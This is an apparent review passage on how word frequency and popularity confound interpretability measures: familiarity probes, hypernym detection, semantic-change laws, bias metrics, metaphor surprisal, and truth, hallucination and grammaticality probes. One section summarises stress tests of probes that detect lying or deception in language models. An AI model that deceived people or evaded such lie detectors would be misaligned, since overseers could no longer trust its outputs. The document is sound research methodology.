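Brzezinka also plotted a curve for each model and group, showing how well the probe separated real names in each popularity decile from invented ones. Of the 48 curves, 27 rose clearly with popularity and none clearly fell. By chance, three or four would be expected to rise and as many to fall. The individual points are noisy because each is based on 30 real and 60 invented names, which gives an uncertainty of about 0.1 around an AUROC of 0.8.

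The curves for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 vary little with popularity, yet probes on their largest models still separated real from invented names with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.86. The probes may rely on how natural a name looks, a cue that obscure and famous real names share. A classifier given only short sequences of letters reached 0.79, so the form of the names could account for much of the probes' performance, but probably not all of it. Changing the question from Polish to English while keeping the names the same made little difference, so the probes are unlikely to rely on the question's wording.

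The best evidence that training on Polish text matters comes from comparing two PLLuM models with the models they were built from. The correlation rises from 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.28 in PLLuM-12B, and from 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.36 in PLLuM-8B. The models in each pair have the same size, architecture and tokenizer, and Brzezinka attributes the whole gain to further pretraining on Polish text. The PLLuM models were also instruction-tuned, which may account for some of the gain if the starting models were not. Across all twelve models, a test that reshuffles which ones count as Polish-adapted gives p = 0.0013. However, as Brzezinka acknowledges, models in one family share training data, so the effective sample is closer to four families.

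The model's accuracy follows a similar gradient. For each real name in a smaller evaluation set, Brzezinka sampled five answers and had another language model judge them. Bielik-11B answered correctly 6% of the time in the least-viewed decile and 68% in the most-viewed. Brzezinka also tested whether the familiarity signal affects behaviour, using Gemma-4-12B, the only model that declined to answer. Moving its vectors towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%, and moving them the other way removed refusals about unknown ones. That direction separates well-known people from a mix of obscure and invented ones, so it may reflect other differences as well as popularity.

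Popularity could explain both the probe's score and the model's accuracy, so the probe is informative only if it helps predict errors after accounting for page views. The likelihood-ratio test, which adjusts for log page views and name group, gives p = 0.013 for Bielik-11B and p < 0.001 for Qwen3-14B. These p-values do not measure how much the probe improves prediction. The Qwen3 result also looks fragile, because only 7 of the 240 real names had mostly correct sampled answers.

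A second comparison uses the average error rate when a model answers only the questions that a score ranks as safest, so lower is better. Brzezinka describes the probe as better than page views on Bielik, but the printed figures are 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views, so they favour page views.

Even a clear gain over a page-view baseline would be hard to interpret, because a probe that detects only training frequency can outperform an inaccurate estimate of it. The page views here come from a recent year, after the models' training data ended, and the lowest decile includes articles with no views.

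## Findings about words that changed after frequency control

Most of the findings about words that changed after researchers controlled for frequency came from fixed formulas applied to word vectors, such as the similarity between two words, or from the probabilities that a language model assigns, rather than from trained probes. Among the findings from trained probes, the ranking of ELMo's layers reversed under a control for memorisation rather than frequency, and the result for WordNet categories in Pythia held after frequency matching.

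A fixed formula has no trained weights, so it can't learn a shortcut from labels. Frequency affects its result only because the vectors encode frequency. A probe can learn to use or ignore that frequency information, so effect sizes measured with fixed formulas won't apply to probes, but most of the controls will.

### Picking the more general word

"Fish" is a hypernym of "cod", a more general term for it. Several measures try to identify the hypernym in a pair by comparing the words that occur near each of the two. One of them, Weeds precision, takes all the neighbours of "cod" in a corpus, weighted by how often they occur with it, and computes the share that also occur near "fish". It then does the same in the other direction. People write about fish in most of the ways they write about cod, but not the reverse, so the first share should be larger.

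Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, compared many untrained measures with trained classifiers. The classifiers were more accurate, but earlier work suggested that they learn only the traits of one word in each pair. Shwartz and colleagues argued that the untrained measures capture the relation between the two words.

Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde (2021), in *More than just Frequency*, compared four of these measures with a rule that picks the more frequent word as the hypernym. They built the vectors by counting neighbouring words in 1.9 billion words of English web text and 880 million words of German. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the hypernym. Guessing gives 50%.

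| Method | WordNet | GermaNet | BLESS | EVALution | Lenci/Benotto | Weeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent word | 73.2 | 73.7 | 62.3 | 69.0 | 76.5 | 76.6 |
| Weeds precision | 72.2 | 74.0 | 57.5 | 64.2 | 77.0 | 74.2 |
| invCL | 73.0 | 73.9 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| SLQS Row | 71.8 | 74.4 | 58.6 | 55.9 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| SLQS | 65.1 | 70.4 | 71.8 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 65.7 |

On every set except BLESS, no measure beats the frequency rule by a full point. The WordNet and GermaNet figures leave out pairs like "dog" and "lapdog", where one word contains the other. The frequency rule scores 93% on these pairs in English and 99% in German.

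Methods with similar accuracy can still make different decisions, so Bott and colleagues compared them across ten equal-sized groups of pairs, ordered by the hypernym's count minus the other word's count. In the first seven groups the hypernym is the more frequent word, so the frequency rule is always right. Weeds precision, invCL and SLQS Row were almost always right there too, but all three were mostly wrong in the last two groups, where the hypernym is the rarer word. The results for invCL were almost the same as those of the frequency rule in all ten groups.

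This is probably because a frequent word occurs near more different words, so it shares more of a rare word's neighbours, whatever the two words mean.

SLQS takes the 50 neighbours most strongly associated with a word and measures how widely those neighbours are used. It did worse than frequency in the first seven groups and better in the last two. Random guessing would show the same pattern, so the stronger evidence for SLQS comes from BLESS, where it beat the frequency rule by 9.5 points. But BLESS builds its pairs from only 200 concrete nouns, and its hypernyms tend to be longer words. Bott and colleagues also tested a rule that picks the shorter word as the hypernym, and it scored 23% on BLESS. Picking the longer word would score up to 77%, more than SLQS.

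Frequency is a real cue here, since general words tend to be more common, and someone building a taxonomy could reasonably use it. But the overlap between neighbours does not add much information beyond the two words' counts. The earlier comparison mostly concerned a different task, telling hypernym pairs from pairs such as synonyms, and Bott and colleagues did not retest that. Their criticism comes partly from researchers involved in the original work, since Schlechtweg is an author of both papers and Schulte im Walde helped to devise SLQS.

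A linear probe on a pair of word vectors can compute the difference between the words' log counts, so it could pick the more frequent word as the hypernym. Studies that probe for relations between words should therefore report accuracy separately for pairs where the hypernym is the rarer word.

### Laws of meaning change

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, trained separate word vectors on text from each decade and rotated them so that consecutive decades lined up. They measured a word's change by the cosine distance between its vectors from consecutive decades. Based on six corpora in four languages, they proposed that frequent words change meaning more slowly (the law of conformity) and that, among equally frequent words, those with more senses change faster (the law of innovation).

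In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested the laws on text in which no meaning could have changed. They sampled 10 million five-word sequences from English fiction for each year from 1900 to 1999 and grouped them by decade. For the control, they shuffled the sequences across decades so that every "decade" contained the same mix. They also tested their own 2015 law that words typical of their category change less.

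The table shows how much of the variation in measured change each set of predictors explained for the 10,000 most frequent words. Compressed vectors have 300 entries and resemble those used in most studies, while uncompressed vectors have an entry for every possible neighbouring word.

| Predictors | Vectors | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Compressed | 67% | 56% |
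| Frequency and number of senses | Compressed | 68% | 60% |
| Frequency and typicality | Compressed | 65% | 60% |
| Frequency | Uncompressed | 8% | 0% |
| Frequency and number of senses | Uncompressed | 9% | 4% |

With compressed vectors, the correlation between word frequency and change was almost the same in the shuffled decades (−0.747) as in the real ones (−0.748).

The cause is sampling noise. If x and y are two independent estimates of the same word's vector, each scaled to length 1, then

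average cosine distance = sum of the variances of the vector's entries

because the squared distance between x and y is twice their cosine distance, and its average is twice the sum of the variances. The measured change is therefore positive even when the meaning stays the same, and it is larger when the estimate is noisier. Dubossarsky and colleagues proved that for vectors of raw counts the average distance falls as the word's count rises. They also proved that, under reasonable conditions, it rises with the number of senses, so noise alone can imitate both of Hamilton and colleagues' laws.

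Compression also affects how strongly word frequency correlates with apparent change. In 30 random samples of text from 1999 alone, the correlation was −0.915 for raw counts. Replacing each count with a score for how far it exceeds chance weakened the correlation to −0.295, but compressing the scores strengthened it again to −0.793, because compression distorts the vectors of rare words more.

Dubossarsky and colleagues conclude that frequency probably plays a small role in meaning change. But the matching correlations are weaker evidence against a real effect than they seem, because real change unrelated to frequency should have diluted the correlation in the real decades, and it did not. The slope was also steeper in the real decades (−0.91 compared with −0.75), so rare words may really change somewhat more, although differences in the kinds of books published each decade could also explain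 the steeper slope.

The case against the law of innovation is less clear than the summary in *Outta Control* suggests. With compressed vectors, the coefficient for number of senses was 0.43 in the real text and 0.40 in the shuffled text. With uncompressed vectors, it was 0.49 in the real text and −0.52 in the shuffled text, so shuffling did not reproduce the law. But the number of senses and frequency are so closely correlated that their individual coefficients are unstable, and together they explain only 9% of the variation.

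A corrected version of Hamilton and colleagues' paper revises the figures for detecting known shifts in meaning and still states the laws of conformity and innovation. *Word Embeddings* (2020), a study of how stable word vectors are, argues that averaging over several aligned samples gives clearly different results for real and control text. If so, some of the artefact comes from instability that more computation can remove. *Words are Malleable* (2017) found that conformity held strongly between the speeches of Britain's Labour and Conservative parties in the Thatcher period, while innovation did not. The conformity result may not support the law, because noise would make rare words differ more between any two sets of text.

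Noise may not decrease with word frequency in newer models. Here each word has one vector per decade, which becomes more stable with more examples, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that BERT's separate vectors for a common word are more scattered than those for a rarer word.

### Gender bias in shuffled text

Researchers often measure gender bias in text by comparing word vectors. The score for a word x is

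bias(x) = average cosine(x, female words) − average cosine(x, male words)

where the female words include "she" and "daughter" and the male words include "he" and "son". A positive score means that x is closer to the female words. One influential study found that such scores for occupations tracked the percentage of women employed in them over time.

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, computed the gender bias score for 222,144 words in English Wikipedia. They used word2vec and GloVe, another method that gives each word one fixed vector. With both methods, common words leaned male on average, and with GloVe, rare words leaned female. To test whether common words simply had more male associations, the researchers randomly shuffled all the words in the corpus five times, trained new vectors each time, and averaged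 the scores. Shuffling kept each word's frequency but removed its meaningful neighbours.

Common words still leaned male, and the lean grew with frequency. For words with about 10,000 or more occurrences, the average score was large compared with the spread of scores among words of similar frequency. Only about 5% of the vocabulary is that common, but it includes most of the words people use every day.

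The male words in the comparison are more frequent than the female ones. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in the corpus and "she" 3.5 million times, while "hers" occurs only 5,706 times. Because word vectors encode frequency, common words tend to be closer to other common words, which in this comparison are mostly male. Valentini and colleagues proposed this explanation but did not test it by choosing male and female words of equal frequency, which would be a simple check.

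They also tested a score that uses counts instead of vectors, the logarithm of how much more often a word occurs near female words than near male ones, relative to how common each group is. This score had no clear link with frequency in either the real or the shuffled text, although it leaned slightly male throughout.

The shuffled text shows that frequency alone can produce the pattern, but it doesn't rule out gender associations in the real text. Those associations could add to the artefact, and how much each contributes is unknown. Valentini and colleagues also did not recompute the occupation result, which compares words with one another and may depend less on the male lean of common words. The imbalance between "he" and "she" is itself a fact about gender in Wikipedia, but counting the two words measures it more directly.

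For probes, a model trained on shuffled text would be a stricter control than the untrained models described earlier, which do not reveal when a probe reads only frequency. It would learn how common each word is and little else. In the noun example, the frequency-only probe should score about 80% on both the real and the shuffled model, which would reveal that it relies on frequency. Training a second model takes a lot of compute, so this control is practical only for small models.

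### Names and regional prejudice

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) linked word vectors to facts outside the text in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, using 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained word2vec on a sample from all areas, then trained a separate copy further on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran the word embedding association test on each copy. This test measures how much closer pleasant words are to typically white names than to typically Black names, then subtracts the same figure for unpleasant words. A higher score suggests more anti-Black bias in the text.

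The researchers then compared the scores with five other measures for each area. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, which equal ordinary correlations in the column without controls.

| Measure for the area | No controls | Relative frequency of Black names | Share of Black residents | Standard controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (reaction-time test) | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
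| Explicit bias (stated warmth) | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.18 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Every coefficient remained statistically significant with the standard controls, which include poverty, education, population and region, but none did when the only control was the frequency of Black names relative to white names. Van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains all five links.

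They trace the problem to people's tendency to use positive words more often than negative ones. Word vectors place common words near other common words, so a rare name ends up closer to negative words. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare on Twitter, and the test score indicates bias. The share of Black residents explains more than half of the variation in how often Black names appear.

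The evidence for segregation doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Its coefficient is −0.12 both with the standard controls and with name frequency, but it is no longer significant with name frequency because the uncertainty is larger. With 214 areas, coefficients around 0.1 are hard to distinguish from zero in any case. The result is more convincing for implicit bias, where the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Explicit bias adds little independent evidence because the two bias measures correlate at 0.89 across areas.

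Before any control, areas with more racial resentment and more opposition to affirmative action had *lower* scores on the word test (first column), which is the wrong direction for a measure of anti-Black bias. This counts against the objection that controlling for name frequency removes a real effect of prejudice, since people in prejudiced areas might talk less about their Black neighbours.

In 2021, Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan, one of the test's inventors, reported a similar result. They found that the test's scores for names typical of ethnic minorities correlate strongly with how often the names occur.

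Frequency could also distort a probe's scores when researchers apply it to items unlike its training data. Suppose they train a probe to separate pleasant from unpleasant words and then use it to score names. Pleasant words are more common on average, so the probe may learn frequency as part of pleasantness and rate rare names as unpleasant. Matching the training words on frequency would remove this correlation from the training data, even though the names would still differ in frequency.

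### Metaphor novelty and surprisal

The last case uses modern language models' probabilities rather than their vectors. Some metaphors, such as attacking an argument, are so conventional that readers hardly notice them, while others, such as "arrested water", are new. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's surprisal at the metaphorical word tracks how novel people find the metaphor. Its largest data set has 15,155 metaphorical words from news, fiction, academic writing and conversation. Crowd workers saw four sentences at a time and chose the most novel and the most conventional metaphor.

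Surprisal correlated with the ratings in all the models tested, most strongly in the smallest. For GPT-2, the rank correlation was 0.42 in the smallest version and 0.36 in the largest. Similar results for reading times had led some researchers to suggest that small models predict language more like people do.

In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß then compared word frequency with surprisal as a predictor of metaphor novelty. They used the eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and 154 training checkpoints of the smallest. In every setting, a word's rarity predicted novelty better than surprisal did.

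The table gives the main rank correlations. The last column gives partial correlations, calculated from the published figures, that adjust surprisal for the word's count in Pythia's training text. Momen and Zarrieß did not report this adjustment.

| Predictor | Correlation with novelty | AUROC for novel metaphors | Correlation with rarity in Pythia's text | Correlation with novelty after adjustment |
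|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity in general English | 0.66 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Rarity in Pythia's text | 0.63 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Surprisal, 70M model, step 128 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Surprisal, 70M model, fully trained | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Surprisal, 12B model, fully trained | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

Surprisal came closest to matching frequency at step 128, when the model had seen only about 268 million of its 300 billion training tokens and surprisal was almost the same as rarity. This fits the country comparisons of Chan and colleagues, in which small models also relied on frequency early in training. A probe that scores best at an early checkpoint may likewise be relying on frequency.

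The advantage of small models also shrinks after adjusting for frequency. The raw correlations are 0.14 higher for the smallest fully trained Pythia model than for the largest, and the adjusted ones are about 0.06 higher. Surprisal still correlates weakly with novelty in both models after the adjustment, and with 15,155 words this is unlikely to be due to chance.

The earlier study by Momen and colleagues gives stronger evidence that surprisal captures more than frequency. One of its other data sets uses 104 words, each in one sentence with a conventional metaphor and one with a novel metaphor. Another uses ten words, each in ten sentences of either kind that GPT-4o wrote. Since the same words appear in both classes, word frequency can't separate them. Surprisal still correlated with novelty, and the larger models did better, the opposite of the pattern in the natural text. These sets are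 small, and the GPT-4o sentences may reflect what that model treats as a novel metaphor.

Frequency may also be part of what the raters judged, since a rare word in a metaphor may make the whole expression seem fresh. General English frequency predicted the ratings slightly better than the counts from Pythia's training text, as one would expect if raters drew on their own experience of words. Momen and Zarrieß call for ratings based on a clearer theory of novelty, because the current ones don't distinguish an unusual word from an unusual use of a common word.

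A probing study of metaphor novelty should therefore use the same word in both kinds of sentence. This controls for the frequency of words but not of their combinations, since "arrested" rarely occurs next to "water". For novelty, matching the combinations as well would be a mistake, because a combination that writers use often is no longer novel.

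## Probes for truth, knowledge and grammaticality

Truth probes are more vulnerable to frequency confounds than most probes of single words, because a language model learns facts from the same counts that can mislead the probe. In some studies, researchers train the probe on true and false statements that they write and the model only reads. The main concern there is co-occurrence counts, because true statements tend to join names that often appear together. In other studies, the model answers questions and researchers label each answer right or wrong, usually to build a detector for hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. The popularity of the question's subject can then predict the label. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) cites 2023 findings that models answered more factual questions correctly when the pretraining text held more relevant documents, and that popularity predicted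 when a model's memory was reliable. A probe trained on such answers may detect that the subject is obscure rather than that the answer is wrong. Other features of the question can also predict the label. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that a detector can learn to predict a correct answer whenever the question offers two choices.

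The link between frequency and errors does not hold everywhere. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), models matched terms to codes in a medical vocabulary, and a concept's frequency correlated at only −0.04 with how often they made up a code for it. But the counts came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries instead of training text, and inaccurate counts weaken a correlation. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models choosing between two scientists made fewer errors when the wrong one was more famous. Perhaps models know enough about famous scientists to rule them out.

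### Paris or Berlin

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested probes on four data sets with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The simplest data set comes from 78 facts: the capitals of 30 countries, the symbols of 20 chemical elements, the authors of 20 works and the orbits of 8 planets. Each fact yields a true and a false statement that differ only in the answer, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Berlin". The probe reads the vector at the last token of the answer. At the best layer, a linear probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 in all three models.

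Choosing the city with the higher co-occurrence count would probably give the right answer for nearly all of these capitals. It would also give Sydney as the capital of Australia if, as seems likely, Australia co-occurs more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Statements about Sydney or Istanbul could therefore separate truth from co-occurrence in a way that statements about Paris and Berlin cannot.

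None of the study's comparisons addresses this problem. Aiersilan compared the linear probe with a more flexible one and with three kinds of detector that need no training. Two of these detectors sample new answers from the prompt and measure how much they vary. Both statements in a pair share a prompt, so these detectors cannot tell them apart, as Aiersilan acknowledges, and they scored between 0.49 and 0.53. The third measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the earlier tokens, and it scored between 0.64 and 0.77. The study has no control task and no baseline based on pair counts or on the probability the model gives each answer. It also trains and tests every probe on the same data set. Aiersilan names transfer to other data as the next step, and *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends such a test along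 with a comparison against naive classifiers.

A probe could also score well on the capitals data set by memorising statements. The data set has 400 items, half of them true, but it covers only 78 facts with two statements each. If the construction is as Aiersilan describes it, the 200 true items include at most 78 different statements. The train-test split balances the classes but does not keep copies of a statement together. If the true items are spread evenly over the 78 statements, about 84% of those in the test set also occur word for word in the probe's training data. A score near 1.000 on these items is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects truth, even before considering co-occurrence.

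### Wrong answers about famous people

Co-occurrence can also cause the model itself to make errors. It may answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training text often mentions the two together, although he was born in Honolulu. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang and colleagues tested whether probes detect such errors. They put 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and labelled the answers as right or wrong.

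They then divided the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so they blocked attention to the name and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token shifted. If the shift exceeded the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that it was based on something the model had learned about the person. Otherwise they called it unassociated.

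The table shows how the answers of LLaMA-3-8B divide. The researchers split the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views.

| Answer | All people | Least-viewed group | Most-viewed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 29% | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 11% | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 60% | 94% | 34% |

Almost all errors about obscure people are unassociated, while 29% of the errors about popular people are associated. Popularity should therefore help to detect unassociated errors but not associated ones. Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested it on 200 of each. They also tested how well the answer's probability and the person's page views each detect errors on their own. The table gives the AUROC averaged over five splits.

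| Method | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

(For Mistral, the paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for page views, 0.81 and 0.57, and for the probe on the name.)

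For unassociated errors in LLaMA, page views alone come within 0.06 of the best probe. About 84% of LLaMA's errors are unassociated, so page views would separate right from wrong answers over the whole question set with an AUROC of about 0.81. A hallucination detector that scores 0.8 on similar questions may therefore have learned only how famous the people in them are.

Page views are no better than guessing at separating associated errors from correct answers. The people behind the two groups are about equally popular, so this comparison works much like a popularity-matched test. LLaMA's last-token probe falls to 0.69 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.72). Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden vectors mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. Brzezinka interprets the familiarity probe the same way.

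The remaining 0.19 above chance could be a signal for truth, but it could also come from the labelling. Every associated error depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, but many correct answers must fall below that average. If half of them do and the other half resemble the associated errors, a score that measured only dependence on the name would reach an AUROC of 0.75 by treating strong dependence as a sign of error. The effect may be small, because the probe on attention to the name, which should measure this dependence most directly, scores only 0.58. A fairer comparison would apply the same threshold to the correct answers and drop those below it.

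Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors while keeping its correct answers. Of the new questions, it then declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so it did not distinguish the last two groups.

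Language models' wrong answers often seem to reflect real associations, such as naming a film's producer instead of its director. Ni and colleagues found that roughly 20 to 40% of ChatGPT's wrong answers about films, songs and basketball players appear with the question's subject in more Wikipedia documents than the right answer does. On such questions, a probe that tracks co-occurrence would score the wrong answer higher.

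### How probable the text is

A second variable often goes along with truth. A language model assigns a probability to any string of text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Researchers usually take the average log probability per token:

(1/T) · Σ log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

where T is the number of tokens and w_t is the token at position t. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, and lower perplexity means more probable text.

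String probability depends on counts. Rare words lower it, and a name that often appears with the subject raises it. Ni and colleagues found that, among ChatGPT's wrong answers, the answer's probability correlated with its co-occurrence count at 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, after controlling for the popularity of both names. For basketball players, whose birthplaces rarely occur with their names, the correlation was only 0.04. A probe can usually read string probability from a model's vectors, since the model computes token probabilities from them.

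Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran an early test of whether truth probes in LLaMA-2 models merely detect probable text. They built a set of 10,000 texts that state no facts, each ending in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token according to the related model LLaMA-13B. A probe trained on this set learns to separate probable from improbable text, so researchers can compare it with a probe trained on true and false statements.

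They also tested negated statements. Across statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability from the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B. Inserting "not" changed the correlation to −0.63, because the model still assigns high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". For statements about the meanings of Spanish words, negation changed the correlation from 0.95 to −0.89. A probe that reads only probability should therefore do well on plain statements but worse than chance on negated ones.

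Negation also breaks the link between truth and co-occurrence, as four statements about Paris illustrate.

| Statement | True? | Do the names often co-occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is in Chile | No | No |
| Paris is not in Chile | Yes | No |

Marks and Tegmark trained some probes on plain and negated statements together, so that the probes would not rely on features whose correlation with truth reverses under negation, such as the "close association" between Beijing and China. Each pair of names appears in one true statement and one false one, so a rule based only on how often the two names occur together gets half of the statements right.

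Marks and Tegmark's plots suggest that models represent something like association. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one that separated true from false negated versions. The two directions were perpendicular in later layers and aligned in still later ones. This would fit an account in which the vectors encode association in early layers and something closer to truth in later ones. Marks and Tegmark conclude that large enough models represent the truth of simple factual statements linearly.

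Even so, a model could get the right label by combining the association between two names with the presence of "not". Such a model would still label "Sydney is Australia's capital" as true. Negated statements therefore rule out the raw pair count as an explanation, but not this combination of association and negation.

### When false statements are equally probable

Later studies changed the false statements. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) started from a data set by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which contains template sentences about topics such as cities and animals. Most of its false statements were made by replacing a correct detail with a random one, as in the claim that hydrogen has an atomic number of 34. Many of these are implausible, so a probe might only have to recognise unlikely text to pick them out.

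Servedio and colleagues built false statements to which the model assigns about the same probability as the true ones. For each true statement, they substituted every other value in the data set and computed the perplexity of each result. They kept a fact only if the true statement was among the 10% of candidates with the lowest perplexity, taking this as a sign that the model knew the fact. They then drew a false version from the candidates whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true statement, favouring the most probable ones.

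The probe was a small network with three hidden layers, trained on all topics but one and tested on the one left out. The table gives its accuracy at layer 16 of Llama 2-7B and layer 20 of OPT-6.7B. The first three rows are averages over the five topics that both data sets share.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 2-7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random false statements | Random false statements | 83% | 72% |
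| Random false statements | Probable false statements | 74% | 65% |
| Probable false statements | Probable false statements | 77% | 64% |
| The model's own answers | The model's own answers | 59% | 58% |

In the new sets, the false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones. A probe that chose the more probable text would do no better than guessing, so an accuracy of 74 to 77% on Llama 2 is good evidence that the vectors carry information beyond string probability. Accuracy varied a lot by topic, and the probe trained on the new data scored 93% on cities but 63% on animals, although the animal set has only 116 statements.

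The result covers only facts that the model finds probable, so it provides little evidence about rare ones. The selection may also introduce a frequency cue. Servedio and colleagues noticed that the models give some values low perplexity whatever the subject, so common values may be more frequent in the false statements. A probe trained on the new data could use this cue, but one trained on random replacements should not have learned it and still scored 74%.

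The last row of the table comes from a stricter test. The researchers asked each model every question in a trivia collection ten times, had GPT-4o mini judge the answers, and kept the questions the model got right about half the time. Because the right and wrong answers come from the same questions, a probe can't separate them by the subject's popularity or the type of question. The probes did only slightly better than chance. They may have relied on those cues in other tests, but a model that gets a question right half the time may also not encode the answer, which would leave little for a probe to find. Training and testing on questions from different trivia websites also made the task harder.

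von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, went further and made the false answer more probable than the true one. Their prompts contain example questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, so the model expects another wrong answer to follow. A probe that tracks probability should then rank the false answer above the true one. They ran eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception on this set and on two others, in which truth conflicts with a character's beliefs or with a formatting instruction. Every one of the eight failed at least one of the three tests.

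A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts that included answers conflicting with an instruction, passed all three tests. The earlier probes' failures therefore seem to come from their training data and not from a lack of truth information in the vectors. However, the prompts change what the model expects next without changing what it saw in pretraining. The pretraining text may still associate the question with the true answer, and a probe that detects this association would pass the likelihood test.

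The same limit applies to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), which trained models on artificial data because natural text confounds truth with style, topic and corpus frequency. In its toy world, every subject has exactly one correct attribute. A small share of the texts gave random attributes throughout, and the rest gave correct ones, so a model could better predict a text's second attribute if it had worked out whether the first was true. True and false texts became linearly separable in these models, although the data offered no cues from style or topic. But the correct attribute was still the one that appeared most often with its subject, and the models had no other way to learn what was true. No frequency control could therefore completely separate truth from co-occurrence in such a world.

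### Grammaticality and string probability

Probes for grammaticality face the probability problem more directly, because linguists have long distinguished grammatical sentences from likely ones. An ungrammatical sentence with a common error, such as "The key to the cabinets are on the table", may be much more likely than a grammatical sentence about a key too rusty for its keyhole. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested whether a model's vectors encode grammaticality separately from probability.

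Researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and books and corrupted each by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few words. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a language model classified 94% of the corrupted sentences as ungrammatical. The researchers trained a linear probe on the vector at each sentence's last token to separate the originals from the corrupted versions. They tested it on sentences that linguists or other people had judged for grammaticality, using six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

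On three English benchmarks, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the average log probability per token did. The advantage mostly carried over to other languages, although the probe was trained only on English. The table shows the AUROC for the largest model, Gemma-2-9B.

| Language | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
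| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The Russian result is the most useful for ruling out probability as the explanation for the probe's scores. In all four models tested on Russian, probability scored below 0.5, so on average the models gave the unacceptable sentences slightly higher probability. A probe that only followed probability would also have scored below 0.5, but the actual probe scored 0.58 to 0.65. Probability did better than the probe in one comparison, picking the grammatical sentence from Dutch pairs that differ only slightly, and it did so in all four models.

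The probe also did worse than string probability at telling plausible from implausible sentences when both were grammatical, as one would expect of a probe for grammar. This makes it less likely that the probe's score merely reflects string probability. The rank correlations between the two scores were only 0.09 to 0.47 on the English benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues also retrained the probe with log probability as an extra input, and found no consistent improvement. This is limited evidence that the probe doesn't rely on probability, because the vectors already contain much of the same information. A linear regression from the vectors explained 51 to 73% of the variation in log probability, depending on the model and on which tokens' vectors it used. The extra input would therefore add little whether or not the probe relied on probability. Wang and colleagues did not run the reverse comparison,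 conditional probing with log probability as the baseline.

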